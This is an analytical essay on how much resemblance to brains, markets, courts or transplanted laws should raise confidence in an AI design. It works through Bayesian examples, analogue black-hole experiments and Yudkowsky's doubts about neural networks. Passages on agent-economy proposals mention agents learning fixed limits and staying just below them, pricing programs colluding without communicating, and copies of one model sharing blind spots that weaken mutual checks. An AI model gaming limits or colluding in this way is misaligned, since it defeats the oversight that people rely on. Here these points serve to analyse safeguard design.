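Mineault and colleagues most want to carry over robust perception and cooperation from brains to AI, and they review several ways of doing it. For perception, researchers would train a model to imitate a brain's sensory system, work out what makes the imitation robust, and build that into AI. For behaviour, they could try to infer the brain's reward functions, the quantities that its learning tends to increase. They could also put an AI through a training sequence modelled on animal evolution.

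In their roadmap, Mineault and colleagues propose copying only the beneficial properties of humans, because humans also go to war, favour their own families and parties, and are easy to manipulate. Even a copy of an admirable person might turn out badly, since identical twins can lead very different lives.

Copying selectively is sensible, but it gives up much of the argument's appeal because it requires knowing which properties to copy. The roadmap concedes that it is very difficult to forecast which properties of the brain matter for safety. It proposes studying the brain at several levels at once, from the tasks it solves down to its cells, so that research at one level may catch what another misses. This is a reasonable research programme, but it also means that evidence that any particular borrowed property helps will have to come from tests on AI systems that have it.

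### Rules that nobody designed

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known version of the argument for institutions. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2021), he wrote that some individuals broke traditional rules and practised new ones, "not because they understood them to be better", and that groups which acted on the new rules prospered more than others. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek*, a review of his book *Rules and Order*, says that inherited rules of conduct are the product of generations of experience and help people act well even though no one can know all the relevant facts.

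One objection is that evolution favours whatever replicates, which need not be good for anyone. *The Evolution of the Market* raises this objection and gives Hayek's reply that selection works mainly between groups, so a rule that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. But the legal scholar Todd Zywicki notes that Hayek never made completely clear at what level this competition takes place or how the winning rules spread. How a rule spread affects what its success is evidence of. If neighbours freely copied a prosperous group's property law, its spread is some evidence that the law makes people prosperous, but if the group conquered its neighbours, the spread may be evidence only that the group was good at fighting.

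Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, rejects as unfounded the accusation that Hayek implied evolved rules must be efficient or desirable in all cases. Even on this sympathetic reading of Hayek, a rule's long survival is evidence that the rule is good, but not proof.

Hayek thought that the rules a society inherits include habits and even prejudices that nobody may be able to put into words. People absorb these by growing up with an institution, so an outsider who copies its statutes gets only the written rules. Hayek's theory is therefore a better argument for leaving a working institution alone than for copying it elsewhere.

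He also thought that people needed new rules mainly to suppress some of their instincts, which had adapted to life in bands of fifteen to forty hunters and gatherers and got in the way of larger societies. If he is right, a product of very long selection, such as the human brain, can become a handicap when its surroundings change. Someone who wants AI to have both the brain's social instincts and the market's rules would have to explain how the two fit together.

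### Markets and courts for AI agents

Recent proposals apply the institutional argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the first AI able to do everything people routinely do may be a network of less capable agents that delegate to one another, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. The paper calls markets a "natural mechanism" for giving such a network good incentives.

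The virtue they expect to carry over is that self-interested participants can still produce a good result together. Prices are supposed to achieve this. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else, so it would pay a higher fee the more closely its text matched what was already there. An agent would deposit a bond before taking on a risky task and lose the bond if an independent overseer found that it had acted negligently. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity became abnormal, as they do on stock exchanges.

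Most of these devices come from market regulators. Tomašev and colleagues explain why an agent market would need them. Careful agents would be slower and more expensive, so careless ones might drive them out. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Anyone who captured the central registry could switch off the safeguards. The source system is therefore a market together with its tax office, courts and insurers, and people's experience with this combination comes from human traders. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice.

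An agent market might also emerge without a designer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) distinguishes agent economies that people build on purpose from those that emerge spontaneously. Arrangements in a spontaneous economy would also undergo selection, but the ones that survived would probably be those that earned money for the agents' owners, whether or not they were safe.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) also borrow from courts and constitutions. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of organising many minds. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, yet the accounting system worked. They compare the usual way of training a model on human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and argue that it can't be extended to billions of agents. They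 would put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents.

They want to borrow from courts a way to get good conduct that does not depend on each participant's character. A courtroom works, they write, because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever occupies them. They also take from the US Founders the principle that power must check power. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and the courts' AI might review the risk assessments that another branch of government produces.

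However, it matters who fills the positions. Human jurors have led different lives and tend to make different mistakes. If three auditors each miss a certain kind of fault one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they will all miss it one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same auditor may all miss it one time in ten. Evans and colleagues would give the systems that check one another distinct values, which may help, but systems with different stated values can still share an underlying model and its blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues rely on their layers of defence failing for largely unrelated reasons. They also mention, as an advantage, that agents may be copies of a single model and so coordinate more easily, but using such copies makes the checks less independent.

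### What the argument needs

A source system's long survival supports a prediction about a new design only if three things are true:

- Selection favoured the source system because it had the virtue in question.
- The part that the designer copies is what produces the virtue.
- The new setting is similar enough to the old one for that part to work in the same way.

Selection may not have favoured the trait a designer wants to copy. Natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners leave descendants, often by cooperating with relatives and neighbours and sometimes by deceiving strangers. Courts survive partly because rulers want disputes to end, and even a wrong verdict can do that. Trial by ordeal lasted for centuries in Europe, but that is not a reason to use it as a model for AI.

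Yudkowsky suggests that brains owe their abilities to long selection, not to neurons. This challenges the claim that the copied part produces the original's abilities. A defender can answer that selection is what makes a copy valuable, as long as the copy includes the arrangement of connections that selection produced. Two proposals in the NeuroAI roadmap, simulating a brain in detail and training a model on brain recordings, would copy some of that arrangement. Another, the evolutionary training sequence, would try to repeat the selection itself, though it is hard to say how much of natural history it would have to include.

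The setting can change in ways that look harmless. Hayek's example was group size. For AI agents, the changes include speed and how easily an agent can split into copies or be replaced.

All three conditions have to hold. If someone gave each an 80% chance, supposing the others held, the chance of all three would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That may be enough to justify building a prototype, but it is much lower than the confidence people usually have in a copied court.

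### Laws that moved to other countries

Governments have copied one another's institutions many times, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the brain. Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) compared 49 countries in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. They classed ten, including England, France and Germany, as origins because they had developed their modern legal systems largely by themselves. The other 39 had received theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

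They called eleven of these 39 countries receptive, either because they had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or because their people already knew its basic principles. Neither was true of the other 28. The researchers then compared the law as written with how well legal institutions worked in practice. They measured the latter by combining five ratings from 1980 to 1995, which covered the courts' efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would seize property or break contracts.

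| | Countries | Shareholder rights on paper | Creditor rights on paper | Legal institutions in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | 10 | 3.00 | 2.00 | Baseline |
| Receptive transplants | 11 | 3.27 | 1.91 | No detectable difference |
| Unreceptive transplants | 28 | 2.89 | 2.58 (26 countries) | 3.0 points lower |

Higher numbers mean stronger legal protection, and none of the differences on paper is statistically significant. If anything, the unreceptive countries had the best written protection for creditors. The difference in practice comes from a regression:

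Legality = 16.7 − 3.0U − 2.1F + 4.3M

Legality is the combined rating. U is 1 for an unreceptive transplant, F is 1 for countries with French-style law, and M is 1 for members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each is 0 otherwise. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, so an unreceptive transplant lowers the rating by 70% of a standard deviation. With different ratings, from 1997 and 1998, the figure was 87%.

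French-style law had a negative effect of 48% of a standard deviation in the main analysis. Across the 49 countries, which legal system a country copied thus mattered less than how the copying went, and legal family alone could not explain the differences between countries. People who argue from a successful system usually focus on showing how good the source is, which was the less important question here.

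Berkowitz and colleagues contrast how Colombia and Japan adopted foreign law. Colombia copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly. Its legislators dropped the rule, then common in Europe, that the state must approve new corporations. They later brought it back from Chilean law, after most other countries had relaxed it. The records contain no reason for either change. Japan began by reorganising its courts in the 1870s and introduced Western law gradually through individual cases. Its drafters worked first from French models and then from German ones, and left room for local custom.

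The study's evidence for adaptation by itself is thin, because only four of the receptive countries (Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan) count as receptive through adaptation alone. Australia, Canada and New Zealand count as familiar with English law because English-speaking settlers brought it, but the settlers also brought much else, which makes the law's effect hard to isolate. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD, compared with 18 of the other 21, so the effects of wealth and of copying are also hard to separate. The unreceptive group includes Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so a poor start did not always prevent later success.

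A larger gap is that the study includes no countries that tried and failed to write a modern legal system from nothing. The researchers admit that they can only speculate about how the transplant countries would have developed without foreign law. The numbers are good evidence that copying an institution's text often fails to reproduce its strengths, but they don't show whether a careless copy is worse than no copy.

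### Courthouses without trials

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes governments that adopted the outward forms of working institutions but got little of the function. Foreign donors helped provide the Solomon Islands with a modern courthouse that cost millions of dollars. People used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In parts of rural India, researchers found 48% of teachers absent in 1996. The government then spent heavily on school buildings, hiring and training, but the preliminary figure for 2008 was also 48%. Mozambique's financial rules received an average grade of B for how they were written and C for how officials carried them out. The officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

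Pritchett and colleagues call this isomorphic mimicry, meaning survival through likeness in form. A stingless fly that looks like a bee gets some of the bee's protection. Similarly, a ministry can win support by getting results or by resembling ministries that do. Resemblance is the easier way if donors pay for modern laws and organisation charts. Selection then favours institutions that look effective, so an institution's long life is poor evidence that it does its job. AI designs could come under the same pressure if customers or regulators accepted a panel of AI "judges" as proof of fairness.

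The paper also estimates how slowly government capability has grown. It puts countries on a scale from Somalia at 1 to Singapore at 10 and assumes that each started at 1 when it became independent. Myanmar had reached 2.5 after sixty years, a gain of 0.025 a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years (7.5/0.025) to match Singapore. The average for the fifteen weakest countries is 672 years.

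That figure is better as an illustration than as a measurement. It averages results of 325, 488 and 1,204 years from three different indicators, and the method produces very large numbers for any country that has barely risen from the bottom of the scale. It also doesn't show that imitation caused the stagnation, because there is no comparison group of similar governments that chose not to copy. The individual cases, which the three researchers picked from places they know well, show only that a copy can match its source in everything an inspector would check and still not do the job.

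### What the successful copies had in common

Defenders of the argument can reply that some transplants succeed. The eleven receptive countries ended up with legal institutions about as effective as those of the origin countries, apparently without centuries of trial and error. Pritchett and colleagues also accept that some solutions work everywhere, and give vaccines as an example. Vaccines work across countries because human immune systems are much alike.

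In the legal cases, the people who had to use the law already understood it or had adapted it to their purposes. *Legal Origin Theory and the transplant effect* (2018) similarly ties success to the receiving country's openness to the new law and demand for it. Berkowitz and colleagues cautiously recommend borrowing from countries with a similar legal heritage, or investing in training and information before adopting the law.

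Institutions with quite different structures can perform equally well. Dutch schools get results at or slightly above the average for rich countries, but the government mostly pays for pupils to attend schools of their choice instead of running a large central service. This weakens the advice to copy everything about a successful system for fear of leaving out something important.

The market proposal for AI agents looks better by this standard than the courtroom one, because Tomašev and colleagues adapt what they borrow. They expect agents to learn any fixed limit and stay just below it, so they would hide some of the limits and keep changing them. Agents built on language models also have some familiarity with courts and markets from their training text, but an agent can know what bankruptcy is without having anything to lose from it. The proposal partly addresses this by tying each agent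 to a legally identified owner, who loses money if a bond is forfeited. People have long experience of how owners respond to such losses. Mechanisms that work through human owners therefore operate in a setting much closer to the original one than mechanisms that depend on punishment deterring the agent itself.

Pritchett and colleagues warn against giving a newly copied institution a full workload before it can handle one. AI developers are better placed than governments to follow that advice, because they can run a small market of agents many times, with and without a given rule, and keep the version that works. Tomašev and colleagues propose starting this way, with prototypes for narrow, controllable uses. The human institution is then a first draft that developers improve by testing versions in the new setting, provided they keep those that prevent harm rather than those that merely resemble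 a well-run market.

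## How far a resemblance should move a probability

The four views disagree about how much more often a given resemblance appears in designs that work than in designs that fail. Yudkowsky would expect little difference until someone can explain how the design works, while people who trust evolution or history expect a large one. If a determination rule holds, the difference is as large as it can be, because no failing design has all the listed features. Forecasters who take the outside view estimate the difference by counting past cases.

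Anyone with even a rough answer can work out how far the resemblance should change a forecast.

### What a resemblance does to the odds

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 untested designs, of which 50 would work, so a design picked at random has a 5% chance of working. Suppose also that 30 of the 50 working designs (60%) resemble the brain in some respect. How much this resemblance should change the 5% estimate for a design depends on how many of the 950 failing designs share it.

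| | All designs | Resemblance common among failures | Resemblance rare among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would work | 50 | 30 (60%) | 30 (60%) |
| Would fail | 950 | 475 (50%) | 57 (6%) |
| Chance that a design works | 5% | 30/505 = 5.9% | 30/87 = 34% |

The general rule comes from dividing the working designs in a column by the failing ones. Among the designs that show the resemblance,

odds of working = prior odds × P(resemblance | works) / P(resemblance | fails)

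where the vertical bar means "if" and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A chance of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. A ratio of 60/50 = 1.2 changes the odds to 1.2 to 19, which is a chance of 5.9%. A ratio of 60/6 = 10 changes them to 10 to 19, or 34%.

The 60% is the same in both cases, but it is usually the only one of these figures that people consider when they argue from a successful system. Failures are harder to count because few people write about designs that failed. Even without that count, we know that a resemblance shared by half of all designs can at most double the chance of success. If 50 of 1,000 designs work and all 50 share the resemblance, they are 50 of the 500 designs that have it, so the chance rises from 5% to 10%.

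This limit helps explain why a good record was such weak evidence for medical devices. In the largest study of recalls, about 89% of devices were never recalled, and about 94% had predicates with no ongoing recall. A predicate with no ongoing recall could therefore have raised a device's chance of avoiding a recall from about 89% to 94% at most.

### The cost of searching for a comparison

The likelihood ratio also depends on how the arguer found the comparison. Suppose, again for illustration, that any one admired system fits a working design with probability 0.3 and a failing design with probability 0.2. If someone chooses the brain as the comparison before seeing the design, and the brain fits, the ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. That would raise a 5% chance that the design works to 7.3%.

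Now suppose the arguer tries ten admired systems, independent of one another, and mentions only one that fits. The chance of finding at least one is

- 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97 for a working design
- 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 for a failing design

The ratio is now only about 1.09, which raises 5% to 5.4%. Almost every design resembles something admirable if people look for long enough.

The audience would learn much more from hearing about all ten attempts. If five of the systems fit and five did not, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5⁵ × (0.7/0.8)⁵, or about 3.9. If only the brain fit, it would be 1.5 × (0.7/0.8)⁹, or about 0.45, so the odds should fall by more than half, even though the brain comparison sounded like mild support on its own.

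Resemblances to real source systems overlap, since a design that resembles a market may well resemble an ant colony too. Ten such comparisons therefore count as fewer than ten independent ones, and searching through them weakens the evidence somewhat less than in this example. But people arguing from analogy can also vary which features they list and how coarsely they describe them, which gives them many more than ten attempts. The simplest protection is to name the source system and the features before looking at the design.

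### When test results replace the resemblance

Smoking causes both yellow fingers and heart disease, so either can be evidence of the other, as Nautilus' *Can analogies reveal the laws of physics* explains. But a doctor who already knows that a patient smokes learns nothing more about the patient's heart from yellow fingers. Philosophers say that smoking "screens off" yellow fingers from heart disease.

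Direct tests can screen off a resemblance in the same way:

P(works | test results and resemblance) = P(works | test results)

Once trials had shown that meperidine relieved pain in people, its resemblance to morphine made no further difference to that question. The resemblance could still matter for questions the trials had not covered. Because morphine is addictive, doctors had good reason to consider the resemblance when judging whether patients would become addicted to meperidine after months of use.

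When a test doesn't settle a question, as most don't, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 90% of working designs pass a preliminary test and 3% of failing ones do. Passing then has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises a 5% chance that a design works to 61%. If the design also has the rare resemblance to the brain, with its ratio of 10, applying both ratios gives 94%. That is correct only if the resemblance and the test result are independent among working designs and also among failing ones. If brain-like designs succeed more often only because they are better at whatever the test measures, the resemblance adds no evidence once the test result is known, and the chance stays at 61%.

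Battleday and Griffiths (2020), in *Analogy as Nonparametric Bayesian Inference over Relational Systems*, simulated how a learner should shift from analogies to direct evidence. Their programs predicted unseen connections in a new system, such as the links between a set of Wikipedia pages. Each system had 30 items and 900 possible connections. One program reused the structure of earlier systems, giving more weight to those that made the observed connections more probable. Another built a theory of the new system from scratch. The first predicted better when few connections had been observed. A combination of the two methods predicted best when it relied on analogies at the start and on a theory of the new system as observations accumulated.

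A similar shift makes sense for AI designs, but only for the conditions that developers have tested. If they have tested an AI court only with advocates less skilled than the judge, the results show only how it performs with those advocates. What lawyers know about clever liars may still be relevant to more skilled advocates.

### Whether an analogy contains anything to update on

The calculations so far assume that someone learns of the resemblance. But a person who already knows how brains work and how a proposed network works observes nothing new by comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this is a problem for Bayesians, who revise their probabilities when they learn new evidence. If H is a hypothesis, K is everything a person already knows, and the evidence E is part of K, then

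P(H | E and K) = P(H | K)

and the probability stays where it was. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. A brand-new hypothesis may not even have a probability to revise.

Adding a rule that good analogies raise probabilities would cause a different problem. In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued against any rule for becoming more confident without new evidence, because people who follow such a rule will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

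The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies help to set the prior probability, the one people start with. Passing the preliminary test above raises a design's probability to only 0.003% if it starts at one in a million, but to 23% if a good analogy justifies starting at one in a hundred. On Salmon's account, the analogy makes the hypothesis serious enough for later evidence to matter but doesn't confirm it, which is close to saying that the idea is worth investigating.

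Other Bayesians allow people to revise their priors without following a rule. Archaeologists do something like this when they rethink old finds in the light of a new comparison. Van Fraassen's objection concerns rules, so it doesn't apply to these revisions. But without a rule, it is hard to distinguish a sensible revision from wishful thinking.

One practical way to estimate a new design's chance of success is to start with the success rate in a class of cases chosen without regard to the resemblance, then apply the likelihood ratio once. The 5% in the example has to be the success rate of designs in general. If it were the success rate of brain-like designs, applying the ratio would count the resemblance to the brain twice.

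A third reply to the problem of old evidence is to get new evidence by experimenting on the source system. Physicists have tried this to learn about black holes, and philosophers have debated what the results show.

### Black holes in the laboratory

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off a faint heat. Nobody expects to detect it soon, because it is far weaker than the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. The calculation also relies on theories that physicists expect to break down below the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, and the radiation has wavelengths shorter than that when traced back to the edge of the black hole.

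In 1981 the physicist William Unruh proposed studying sound in a moving fluid instead of light near a black hole. If water drains out of a bath faster than sound travels through it, sound from below the drain cannot get out, just as light cannot leave a black hole. Unruh showed that sound in such a "dumb hole" obeys equations of the same form as those for light near a black hole, and that the same reasoning predicts that the dumb hole gives off faint sound. His calculation has the same kind of weak point as the one for black holes, because it treats the fluid as smooth even at wavelengths shorter than the gaps between atoms. If dumb holes do radiate, this weak point does not invalidate the prediction, at least for fluids.

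Experimenters have since reported signs of the effect in water waves. In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported it in a Bose-Einstein condensate, an extremely cold gas whose atoms behave as a single fluid. In 2017 the philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued that such results could confirm Hawking's prediction about real black holes. Winsberg told Nautilus that if the modelling assumptions don't mislead physicists about sound, there is good reason to think they don't mislead physicists about black holes either.

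The argument depends on universality, meaning that an effect appears in systems made of different things because the small-scale details don't matter. In 2005, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated that Hawking's effect is universal under certain conditions. Finding the effect in several kinds of fluid would support that claim experimentally.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turned the argument into a calculation. Let X be the claim that physics at extremely short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation. If X is true, Hawking's model is more likely to be right about black holes, and Unruh's is more likely to be right about fluids. Seeing the radiation in a laboratory therefore supports X, and through X it supports Hawking's model. The probability of Hawking's model rises by

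Δ = x(1 − x)(m₁ − m₀)(r − 1) / (xr + 1 − x)

- x is the prior probability of X.
- m₁ and m₀ are the probabilities that Hawking's model is right if X is true and if X is false.
- r is the likelihood ratio of the laboratory results for X.

For example, let x be 0.6, m₁ 0.9 and m₀ 0.1, and let each kind of experiment have a ratio of 1.9. Hawking's model then starts with a probability of 58%. One successful experiment raises it to 69%, and four different kinds, with a combined ratio of 1.9⁴ or about 13, raise it to 86%. No number of experiments can raise it above 90%, because that is its probability if X is certain. Using somewhat similar figures, Dardashti and colleagues found that three or four kinds of experiment could provide nearly all the support available.

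They also proved that, when X is more likely than not, an experiment supports Hawking's model more if physicists were less sure beforehand that their model of the laboratory system was right. An experiment on superfluid helium-3 should therefore be more informative than one on a Bose-Einstein condensate, which physicists understand better. The same reasoning applies to admired systems, whose successes are usually well known already. People already know that courts often reach correct verdicts, so another correct verdict is hardly evidence about an AI judge. An experiment on human juries could provide evidence if its outcome was in doubt beforehand.

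### The charge of begging the question

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that Dardashti and his co-authors assume what they want to show. The critics argue that experiments on laboratory fluids can support the claim that anything correctly described by current black hole theory will radiate, but not the claim that actual black holes radiate. The second claim requires assuming that the theory describes real black holes, and physicists wanted to detect Hawking radiation partly to test that assumption.

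Crowther and colleagues add that Unruh and Schützhold's conditions conflict with relativity at very small scales, and that ordinary experiments make such a conflict unlikely. They also find it absurd that physicists could become ever more certain about black holes without observing one. They compare this with a disagreement about consciousness. A functionalist might think there is a 75% chance that anything organised in the right way is conscious, while a dualist might put the chance at 1%. Observing thousands of conscious humans would not help either of them find out whether the population of China as a whole is conscious. Crowther and colleagues still think the fluid experiments help explore the theory and show how robust the effect is in fluids.

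Evans and Thébault, in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, answer that all reasoning from evidence has to give a hypothesis some chance of being true at the start. If that begged the question, nobody could learn anything from experiments. They also point out that physicists know a lot about the nuclear reactions in the cores of stars, although light from those reactions cannot reach us directly. Experiments on earth supported the theory of these reactions well even before physicists detected neutrinos, particles that escape from the core.

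The example of stars is a good answer to anyone who thinks we can't have evidence about inaccessible places, but a weaker answer to Crowther and colleagues. A star contains the same kinds of particles as a laboratory, whereas the laboratory model of a black hole is made of water and the black hole is not. The abstract of *Beyond the limits of analogue experiments*, a 2022 conference talk from the critics' side, similarly argues that we need independent support for the claim that the two systems are of the same type, and that asking for it does not mean doubting in general that we can learn from experience.

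### The link between the two systems

*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* uses two boxes to show where the support comes from. A coin toss decides whether both boxes get a coin biased towards heads or both get a coin biased towards tails. Somebody then takes one box away and tosses the coin from the other, which lands heads. That is evidence that the missing coin is also biased towards heads, but only because the set-up gave both coins the same bias. The paper argues that Dardashti and colleagues likewise built a link between fluids and black holes into their calculation by making both depend on X.

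Now suppose that nobody is sure whether the boxes are linked, and that each biased coin lands its favoured way 80% of the time. If the boxes are linked, one head raises the chance that the missing coin favours heads from 50% to 80%. If a separate toss decided what went into each box, the chance stays at 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of a link should therefore put the chance at 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%. Tossing the coin in the remaining box forever could raise this to 65% at most, and would never show whether the boxes were linked.

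Both sides are partly right. Even if the link between two systems is uncertain, evidence about one can give some support to claims about the other, as Dardashti and colleagues hold. But experiments on the source system alone can't establish that link, as Crowther and colleagues worry.

The strength of the link for black holes is still unknown. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, note that Unruh and Schützhold showed only what follows if the conditions they assumed hold, and that nobody knows whether black holes meet them. If x in the calculation above were 0.05 instead of 0.6, the first experiment would raise the probability of Hawking's model by about 3 percentage points instead of 11. Nappo and Cangiotti still think the experiments give limited support, as ordinary analogies can. Galileo could not check independently that light behaves on the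 moon as it does on earth, but his comparison of shadows was some evidence of lunar mountains.

Grace Field, another philosopher, sets a stricter standard. According to the *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics, Field argues that universality arguments can't justify an inference from one system to the other unless people know that the two are relevantly alike at small scales or can observe the large-scale behaviour of both. Physicists disagree too. *On the nature of the black hole information problem* (2025) treats results from fluids as corroboration, while *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) favours treating the experiments as simulations rather than as evidence for Hawking radiation.

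A link is much easier to establish when people can examine both systems. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* describes research on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which the nerve cells that control muscles die. Humans have a gene called SMN1 and a less effective backup, SMN2. Mice have only one such gene and never develop the disease naturally. Researchers therefore deleted one copy of the mouse gene and altered the other to resemble the human backup. The altered mice develop the disease, and experiments on them have helped to produce treatments for people. Because the researchers could study human patients, they knew which difference mattered and altered the mice to remove it.

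An AI design is more like a human patient than a black hole in this respect, because developers can usually build a version and observe it. They can also test whether findings about one system carry over to another, using a method that Evans and Thébault recommend for fluids, in which researchers predict from one accessible system to another and then check the prediction. Researchers could find out which changes to a jury's procedure improve human verdicts, predict from this which changes will help a panel of AI judges, and count how many predictions come true. If most do, the next discovery about juries should noticeably change the forecast for an AI panel, but it should hardly change the forecast if the predictions come true no more often than those made without the jury findings.

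## What the success of neural networks shows about the comparison with the brain

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued against arguments from resemblance, using as his main example the expectation that neural networks would think because brains do. Neural networks are now the leading approach to AI. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2025 Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and later networks are more capable.

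In one of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky compared people who expected a neural network to think to someone who builds a computer in the shape of a small person and waits for it to get up and walk. A reader who later returned to the essays quoted this passage and wrote "This has aged poorly" about it.

This looks like the worst possible case for people who dismiss resemblance. How bad it is depends on which of these claims someone has in mind:

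- Neural networks would work.
- They would work because of what they share with brains.
- Their likeness to brains was a good reason, at the time, to expect them to work.

The success of neural networks confirms only the prediction that they would work. People who predicted it because networks resemble the brain could still be wrong about why they work. The Montgolfier brothers, for example, were right that their balloon would fly, but they thought smoke lifted it, when the cause was hot air.

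### What Yudkowsky got wrong

Yudkowsky's defenders say he claimed only that sharing one feature with the brain isn't enough to give a system the brain's intelligence, not that nobody could build an AI from neural networks. This defense is mostly fair. He also wrote in 2008 that thirty years of disappointing results from neural networks did not justify any particular conclusion.

But the passage that the reader quoted goes further, making an exception only for a network as similar to human brains as human brains are to each other. That standard was much too strict, because Gemini solves hard problems in mathematics and is nowhere near that similar to a brain. In a 2007 parable about people who don't understand arithmetic, Yudkowsky also made fun of the idea that a network could learn to do sums without its makers ever knowing how, which is roughly what happened.

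He has since admitted part of this. In 2021 he expected a network like OpenAI's GPT-3, scaled up to human size, to level off not very far beyond GPT-3. In a 2023 interview he said GPT-4 had gone past where he thought the approach would lead, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. But in a talk the same year he still called the systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" that nobody understands.

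The complaint is accurate, but it gives little support to the view that a resemblance is no evidence until someone explains the design. Developers built these systems without that explanation. When they trust one, it is because they have measured what it can do, much as the Wright brothers trusted their tables.

### How much of the brain is in a current network

Neural networks and brains both have a great many simple units and store what they learn in the strengths of the connections between those units, at least roughly.

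Training is quite different. Developers use a method called backpropagation. The network makes a prediction, a program measures the error E, and then it works backwards through the layers to calculate how E would change if each connection w were slightly stronger. It adjusts every connection by the rule

new w = w − η × ∂E/∂w

where ∂E/∂w is that rate of change and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Repeating this over a huge quantity of text makes the errors small. Nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that sends such exact corrections back through the same connections, although some neuroscientists think that brains do something approximately equivalent.

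The leading language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Transformers owe less to biology than most earlier networks did. Their main component is called attention. For each word, it scores how relevant every earlier word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the information attached to those words. Attention is named after a human ability, but a transformer can access thousands of earlier words exactly, which no person can do.

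Some neural networks also train on far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculated that the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3 would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play.

Neural networks and brains therefore share only a few, very general features, and their known differences include how they learn, which one would have expected to matter. Anyone who predicted that neural networks would succeed because they resemble the brain was right, even though the networks lack most of the features of the brain that a neuroscientist would list.

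### Sutton's explanation and the case for the brain

The computer scientist Richard Sutton offered another explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in seventy years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their ideas about how people think into their programs, and that this helped only for a while. In the end, he wrote, two general methods, search and learning, did better because they kept improving as computers got cheaper. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs that imitated human understanding of the game. General methods also came to do better in speech recognition and computer vision.

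On this account, neural networks succeeded because their performance improves with more computation and data. Their likeness to the brain is incidental, and imitating it more closely would probably have made them perform worse.

The best evidence on the other side comes from vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges in small patches of its field of view. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima designed a network with layers of similar detectors, and later researchers trained such networks by backpropagation. These convolutional networks apply one small set of weights at every position in an image. Connecting every pixel of a 100 × 100 image to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million weights, while a 3 × 3 detector that slides across the image takes nine. In 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet won an image recognition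 contest by a wide margin and set off the present boom in neural networks.

Fully connected networks had not scaled well, so the comparison with the brain seems to have led researchers to a structure that mattered. Sutton himself listed convolution among the few built-in ideas that modern vision systems had kept.

Even convolution turned out to be unnecessary with enough training data. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers on images with hardly any built-in assumptions about vision. The transformers did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks when both had about a million training images, and as well or better with 300 million. The borrowed structure helped when data were scarce. Battleday and Griffiths found the same pattern in their simulations, where analogies helped most at the start.

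The two explanations overlap, because neural networks and brains both learn by adjusting connections. To separate the explanations, someone would have to take a general learning method that looks nothing like a brain and spend as much money and computation on it as has been spent on neural networks. As far as anyone knows, nobody has done this, so it is hard to say how much of the networks' success comes from their likeness to brains.

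The likeness to the brain was good evidence that some arrangement of neuron-like units could think, since one already did. One commentator recalls finding that argument obviously correct in the 2000s, when the best networks had achieved little beyond reading handwritten digits. The argument kept some people working on networks through decades of poor results, and they were right to continue. But it gave no evidence about which network would work, or when. The networks that failed in those decades also resembled the brain, so the resemblance couldn't raise the odds for any particular design by much.

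### The brain as a source of numbers

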